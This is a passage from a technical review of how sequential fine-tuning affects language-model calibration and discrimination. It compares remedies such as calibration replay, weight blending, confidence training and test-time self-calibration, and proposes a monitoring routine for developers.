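*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* found that calibration also depends on the source of a model's accuracy. It varied models' size, memory, reasoning, numerical precision and access to evidence, and models with similar accuracy often had very different calibration. Partial or outdated memory caused more overconfidence than complete ignorance did. If later training leaves a model with only a partial memory of an earlier domain, the model could become overconfident in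 that domain.

These comparisons show that stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable discrimination. Because they are between different models or conditions, they don't establish that fine-tuning erases self-knowledge.

Cacioli also tested Llama-3-8B before and after instruction tuning. Its AUROC fell only from 0.847 to 0.833, while its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 58.4%. In the earlier comparison of five base models with their tuned versions, the spread of meanings across sampled answers lost nearly all its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The contrast is consistent with tuning ruining one measure of confidence and sparing another, but it is only suggestive because the questions and most of the models differed.

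The automatic scorer in the first versions of Cacioli's paper often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. Correcting this error raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and lowered its AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. Fine-tuning often changes how long a model's answers are, so the same error could distort comparisons of a model before and after training, either by creating an apparent loss of discrimination or by hiding a real one.

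### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested several measures of confidence at each step of a domain sequence. Researchers could do this by training one model on medical, then legal, then financial questions. Before the first round and after each one, they would give it the same test questions from all three domains and record at least five measures:

- its stated confidence
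- the probability of its answer
- the agreement among ten sampled answers
- the output of a frozen probe, trained once on the original model
- the output of a refitted probe, trained again after each round

The probes would be trained on questions outside the test set to predict whether the model's answers are right. If the AUROC of stated confidence falls in a domain, the other measures would help explain why.

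| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Sampling agreement | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Holds or falls | The information survives, but the model no longer states it |
| Falls | Holds | Holds or falls | The information has changed form, or the new probe has learned which topics are hard |
| Falls | Falls | Holds | The information still affects the answers, but the probes miss it |
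| Falls | Falls | Falls | The information is gone, or none of these measures can find it |

The researchers could test whether the refitted probe is only detecting topic difficulty by training a separate classifier to predict the model's mistakes from the question text alone. If the probe did no better than this classifier, the probe's success wouldn't show that any self-knowledge had survived.

Studies should report results separately for two groups of questions. When the model gives the same answer before and after a round of fine-tuning, correctness is unchanged, so any change in AUROC must come from the model's confidence. When an answer has gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the results show whether confidence fell or rose to match.

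The second group could be small. If 10% of 1,000 questions change, the share on which the right answer ranks higher has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This is larger than the six-point gap between self-consistency and the oracle in the Marin test. With 5,000 questions per domain, the margin would be about four points.

Qwen fine-tuned on chemistry and tool use would be a natural first model to test, because its stated confidence no longer distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Sampling ten answers to each question would show whether its answers still vary more on the tool calls it gets wrong. The test would need far more questions than the roughly 68 on tool use in the original experiment.

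## What prevents or repairs the loss?

The right remedy depends on whether training has damaged calibration, discrimination or both. The table sorts the main remedies by what they change.

| What the remedy changes | Restores calibration? | Restores discrimination? | Main cost | Tested over several rounds of fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, refitted for each task | Restores coverage, but leaves ECE as it was | No | 200 labelled questions per task | Yes |
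| The way of measuring confidence | Often | Often | Several model runs per question | No |
| Weights, blended with an earlier model's | Partly | Not measured | Weaker instruction following and safety | No |
| The learning rate | Unclear | Not measured | Little | No |
| The training target for confidence | Mostly | Mostly | Many sampled answers, usually checked | Yes, on two domains |
| Stated confidence, adjusted during use | Yes | On one model out of four | Two to five times the running cost | No, but on four domains in turn |

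Ordinary replay, which prevented less than a third of the coverage loss in the language-model sequences, is mainly a way to protect accuracy.

### Refitting thresholds after each round

Shihab and colleagues propose calibration replay, which leaves the model unchanged and refits the threshold for its sets of candidate answers. For a 90% coverage target, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 200 labelled questions from each task and never train on them.
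2. Fine-tune the model on the next task.
3. Run the new model on the stored questions from every task so far, and compute the nonconformity score of each right answer.
4. For each task, sort the 200 scores from lowest to highest and take the 181st as the new threshold.
5. Use each task's own threshold for new questions from that task, and repeat from step 2 when the next task arrives.

They compared this with simpler strategies on Llama-3 8B after the mixed sequence.

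| Strategy | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One threshold, fitted on the latest task | 12.8 |
| A separate temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, fitted on all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay | 1.8 |
| A separate threshold for each task, fitted on 1,000 fresh questions | 1.1 |

Calibration replay cut the average coverage loss across all five models and seven sequences from 20.6 points to about 1.5. It also worked when combined with each of the ten methods for protecting accuracy, and it made the loss depend much less on task order. The standard deviation of Pythia 1.4B's coverage loss over five random orders of the GLUE tasks fell from 4.1 points to 0.3.

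A pooled threshold does worse because it guarantees coverage only for the mixture of tasks. With 200 medical and 200 legal questions, a 90% threshold leaves out roughly the 40 highest scores. If all 40 belong to legal questions, coverage is 100% on medicine and 80% on law. Shihab and colleagues prove that the shortfall on one task can be as large as the total variation distance between that task and the mixture.

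The remaining 1.8 points are probably chance. With 200 stored questions, the true coverage of a refitted threshold varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about two points. Larger buffers reduce this variation. The average loss was 4.8 points with 50 questions per task, 2.9 with 100, 0.9 with 500 and 0.6 with 1,000. Shihab and colleagues also prove a worst-case limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, a buffer of m questions gives coverage within this distance of the target:

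√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

For 200 questions and 95% probability, the limit is 9.6 points, so the results were much better than the proof requires.

The claimed saving in storage is less convincing. Shihab and colleagues compare 1,600 stored questions for eight tasks with roughly 100,000 for ordinary replay of 1% of the training data. But their appendix lists 10,000 training examples per task, so 1% of the data for eight tasks is only 800 examples. The method's real saving is in training, because the model doesn't have to be trained on the stored questions.

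### Does recovery prove that only the threshold was out of date?

Shihab and colleagues conclude that the threshold had become stale and that the model had not lost any ability. But refitting the threshold restores coverage for any model, so restored coverage doesn't show that the model kept its ability. Their recovery theorem doesn't show this either, because its proof uses only the rank of each score and doesn't assume that the scores contain any information about which option is right.

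With random scores, a 90% threshold on four-option questions would give sets averaging 3.6 options. Something similar may have happened on MNLI before any fine-tuning, when Pythia 1.4B was no better than chance. If its scores were uninformative, its 87% coverage came from sets averaging about 2.6 of the three possible answers.

Shihab and colleagues don't report the sizes of their prediction sets, which could show whether the model lost useful information in training. If the sets average 1.5 options before training and again after training with a refitted threshold, the model has probably kept its ability to narrow down the answer, and only the threshold needed to change. If they grow from 1.5 options to three, training has destroyed useful information, even though coverage is back at 90%.

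Calibration replay also doesn't change any confidence values, so it can't improve ECE or AUROC. In the comparison with other methods, it lost only 1.9 points of accuracy, which is puzzling. That result may come from a run that combined it with a method for protecting accuracy, but the paper doesn't say so.

### Measuring confidence in another way

A developer can also use the stored questions to recalibrate ordinary confidence values, but this helps little if those values no longer carry information.

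In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Llama 3.2-3B answered 2,000 questions from four domains, and its stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.510). Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.170 to 0.047, but AUROC stayed at chance (0.504), and the fitted temperature was an extreme 17.6, which squeezed every confidence value into the range from 0.44 to 0.56.

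Another measure of confidence did much better on the same answers. The researchers asked the model whether its answer was true, asked the same about several alternative answers, and compared the probabilities it gave to "True":

Confidence = e^(P(answer)/τ) / [e^(P(answer)/τ) + Σ e^(P(alternative)/τ)]

The comparison with alternatives corrects for a model's tendency to agree with whatever answer it is given. The setting τ controls how strongly small differences count. With this measure, Llama 3.2-3B's AUROC rose to 0.694 and its ECE fell to 0.065. On the three other models in the main test, AUROC rose by 0.034 to 0.092.

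This self-check takes about six times as much computation as asking the model for a number. On Qwen 2.5-3B, it was less well calibrated than stated confidence at every value of τ. The study presents the method as needing no labelled answers, but for each of the four main models it used the τ with the lowest ECE among the five values in its published comparison, and calculating ECE requires labelled answers.

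These models had not recently been fine-tuned on one domain after another. After such training, the self-check would help only if fine-tuning had damaged the model's stated confidence more than its ability to judge its own answers.

### Blending in an earlier model's weights

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blended instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average of the two old ones:

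New weight = (1 − λ) × base weight + λ × tuned weight

The main results come from a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Neither version needs training. The table shows results for Gemma-3 12B. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten answer options each. A higher ToxiGen score means safer output.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | Instruction following | ToxiGen score |
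|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The halfway blend was more accurate than either the base or the tuned model and had half the tuned model's ECE. But its ECE of 0.265 is still severe miscalibration, and it followed instructions far less reliably. Blending in only 10% of the base model barely affected instruction following, but it removed about two-thirds of the improvement in the ToxiGen score.

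The trade-off was better for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard reasoning tasks. With λ at 0.9, ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074 while accuracy stayed at about 51%.

Hu and colleagues measured calibration only by ECE, so the effect on discrimination is unknown. They also blended models across only one stage of training, not a sequence. After several rounds, it isn't obvious which earlier model to blend with. The original model probably has the best calibration, but blending with it dilutes everything learned since. The model from the previous round may already be overconfident.

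*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* also tested a halfway blend, which didn't help. After Qwen3-4B learned facts about invented authors, its Brier score on TruthfulQA rose by 0.175 with blending and 0.147 with standard fine-tuning. After training on Galician text or chemistry, the two methods differed by at most 0.005. The study chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, so the blended model may have come from more aggressive training.

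### Lowering the learning rate on difficult batches

FINCH, the main method in that study, takes smaller steps when the training loss is high. It protected Qwen3-4B's general abilities well, but its effect on confidence is less clear. The table shows the change, in points, in the model's TruthfulQA results after one round of training on each task.

| New task | Brier score, standard | Brier score, FINCH | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, FINCH |
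|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authors | +14.7 | +9.1 | −13.9 | −2.6 |
| Galician | +6.2 | +3.3 | −7.8 | −4.0 |
| Chemistry | +1.4 | +2.6 | −5.9 | +0.2 |

FINCH raised the Brier score less than standard fine-tuning did on two of the three tasks. However, standard fine-tuning reduced accuracy more on all three, which also affects the Brier score.

A rough calculation suggests that FINCH's smaller loss of accuracy could explain its whole advantage. If a model gives every answer 90% confidence, each point of lost accuracy adds 0.8 points to its Brier score. On the invented authors, lost accuracy would then account for 11.1 points of the 14.7-point rise under standard fine-tuning, but only 2.1 points of the 9.1-point rise under FINCH. The rise not explained by accuracy would be 3.6 points for standard fine-tuning and 7.0 for FINCH. On Galician, lost accuracy would account for almost all of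 the rise under both methods.

The study doesn't report average confidence, so these figures are illustrative, but they show that the Brier results can't establish whether FINCH preserves calibration or discrimination. FINCH may be worth using to protect accuracy, but a developer would need to check confidence separately.

### Training confidence directly

Three remedies described earlier change how a model learns its answers. CogCalib penalises high confidence on known examples, early-model anchoring keeps predictions close to those of an earlier version, and Xiao and colleagues fine-tune preference-trained models on questions with known answers. All three lowered ECE, but none has been shown to restore discrimination in language models. Training a model to state its confidence addresses both calibration error and poor discrimination more directly.

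*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* derived its confidence targets in two steps. The researchers sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then looked up how accurate the model was at that level of agreement and trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. If answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the target was about 60%.

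When the researchers skipped the second step and trained the model to state its raw agreement between samples, AUROC was about the same, but ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. The discrimination therefore came from agreement between samples, while the calibration depended on the checked answers used in the second step.

For GPT-4.1-mini on school mathematics, the full method raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut ECE from 0.75 to 0.04. Adding a little random noise to the targets also made tied confidence values rarer. On trivia questions, the model used 81 different values with the noise and 12 without it.

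The gains were smaller in new domains. The table shows results after training on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia together. The last two columns are for a version that also learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

| Test domain | AUROC before | ECE before | AUROC, stated confidence only | ECE, stated confidence only | AUROC, both tasks | ECE, both tasks |
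|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Discrimination improved in all three new domains, but calibration got worse on common misconceptions. Training models only to compare questions did not improve their stated confidence, and training them only to state confidence did not reliably improve their comparisons. Training on both tasks gave the best discrimination, but for Llama-3.1-70B it led to worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

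The models in this study learned the three domains together, with little sign of interference. The study did not test whether the skill would survive a later round of legal or financial training.

Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the two-domain experiment in which they replaced near-certainty in the training examples with the model's own success rate. With this change, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.126 instead of 0.513 after training on tool use and then chemistry, and a strict pairwise ranking score of 0.662 instead of 0.230. Its accuracy was about the same.

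This is the best evidence that a remedy can protect both calibration and discrimination over more than one round. But it covers only two domains and tests the model on the domain it learned last. The correction was also uneven after a single round. Olmo's confidence on tool use was still 17 points above its accuracy, while Qwen's confidence on chemistry was 12 points below its accuracy.

Another limit of using a success rate as the target is that every attempt at a question gets the same number, so the model learns to recognise difficult questions but not bad attempts. CalibSFT, the method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, averages the success rate with the result of the individual attempt. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right attempt and 30% for a wrong one. The average target over all attempts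 is still 60%. To avoid teaching mistakes, the method trains the model on the reasoning only when the answer is right.

CalibSFT prepares a model for reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence estimates. Used alone, this reinforcement learning lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but did not raise its AUROC, because it can reward only the confidence values that a model produces. In the models examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a stated confidence below 0.5.

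Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time, but states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of attempts and 0.3 in the other 1%. Stating 0.3 earns a higher reward, but because the model rarely does so, reinforcement learning pushes it towards that value about 25 times more weakly than if the two values were equally common. A model like the fine-tuned Qwen, which states a confidence of nearly 1 for every tool-use answer, would therefore be very hard to repair with reinforcement learning alone. When CalibSFT was applied first, both calibration and discrimination improved across five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

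Even among methods that train confidence directly, one can be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking answers by confidence. Finlay and colleagues found that some competing methods ranked answers slightly better than theirs (higher AUROC) but had higher expected calibration error (ECE). On a set of very hard factual questions, one competitor had lower ECE but worse AUROC than their method.

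### Adjusting confidence during use

The self-check described above can also train a model while it is in use. SECL, the main method in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, detects changes in the model's average uncertainty, which may mean that a new kind of question has arrived. After a change, it runs the self-check on the next 50 questions, using a frozen copy of the original model. When the self-check and the stated confidence clearly differ, a small LoRA update moves the stated confidence towards the self-check. The update's target is always within 0.075 of the current stated confidence, which limits the effect of any one unreliable self-check.

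The researchers gave four small models 500 questions each on school mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions, in that order. Updates from one domain carried over to the next.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with SECL | AUROC before | AUROC with SECL | AUROC of the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.718 |
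| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.650 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.675 |

ECE fell by between 56% and 78%, and overall accuracy changed by less than one point. But AUROC fell on three of the four models and was lower than the self-check's on all four. The updates transferred the self-check's general level of confidence much better than its ranking of the answers.

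Llama 3.2-3B's gain in AUROC is also less impressive than it looks. On common misconceptions, the model initially tended to state higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, with an AUROC of 0.301. SECL raised this to 0.454, which is still below chance, while AUROC on general knowledge fell from 0.601 to 0.549.

The order of the domains also mattered. When the researchers reversed it, ECE fell by only 16% to 60%. They scored each domain as its questions arrived, so the results don't show whether the model was still well calibrated on mathematics after adapting to the other three domains.

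SECL also depends heavily on the signal it copies. When the researchers replaced the self-check with agreement across ten samples, Llama 3.2-3B's ECE rose to 0.432, far worse than with no training. This dependence would be a problem in sequential fine-tuning, because a copy of the model frozen before the sequence would lack what the model had learned since, and one frozen afterwards might already have a damaged self-check.

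### A monitoring routine for repeated fine-tuning

Nobody appears to have tested a complete routine for catching calibration forgetting. The routine below, for developers who fine-tune the same model repeatedly, is an inference from the results in this report.

1. Before the first round, set aside two groups of labelled questions for every domain that matters, including domains that won't get any training. Use about 200 per domain for refitting thresholds and at least 1,000 for testing. Never train on either group.
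2. Run the original model on all of them. For each answer, save whether it is right, the stated confidence and the probability of the answer. On part of the test group, also run a more expensive measure, such as agreement across ten samples.
3. After each round, repeat this for every domain with the same prompts. Compare accuracy, ECE and AUROC with both the original model and the previous round, since small losses can add up.
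4. Refit each domain's threshold on its 200 questions, then check it on the test group. Record how many answers now go to a human reviewer or, if the system uses candidate sets, how large the sets are.
5. Use the pattern of changes to choose a remedy.

| What changed in a domain | What to do |
|---|---|
| ECE or coverage got worse, but AUROC held | Refit the threshold and recalibrate that domain |
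| AUROC fell for stated confidence, but held for another measure | Switch to the other measure, or retrain stated confidence |
| AUROC fell for every measure | Return to the previous model or change the training data, and review more answers in the meantime |
| Accuracy fell too | Treat the forgetting first, for example with replay, then test confidence again |

The test group has to be larger because discrimination is harder to measure than coverage. If a model is right 80% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80, the AUROC's margin of error is about 0.07 with 200 questions and 0.03 with 1,000. A developer who relied on the 200 stored questions could easily miss a drop from 0.80 to 0.75.

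If stated confidence needs retraining, it makes sense to retrain it after the last domain round, on questions from every domain. The targets should come from fresh attempts by the current model, because its earlier success rates may no longer apply. This retraining is also a round of fine-tuning, so the model needs the same tests again before release.
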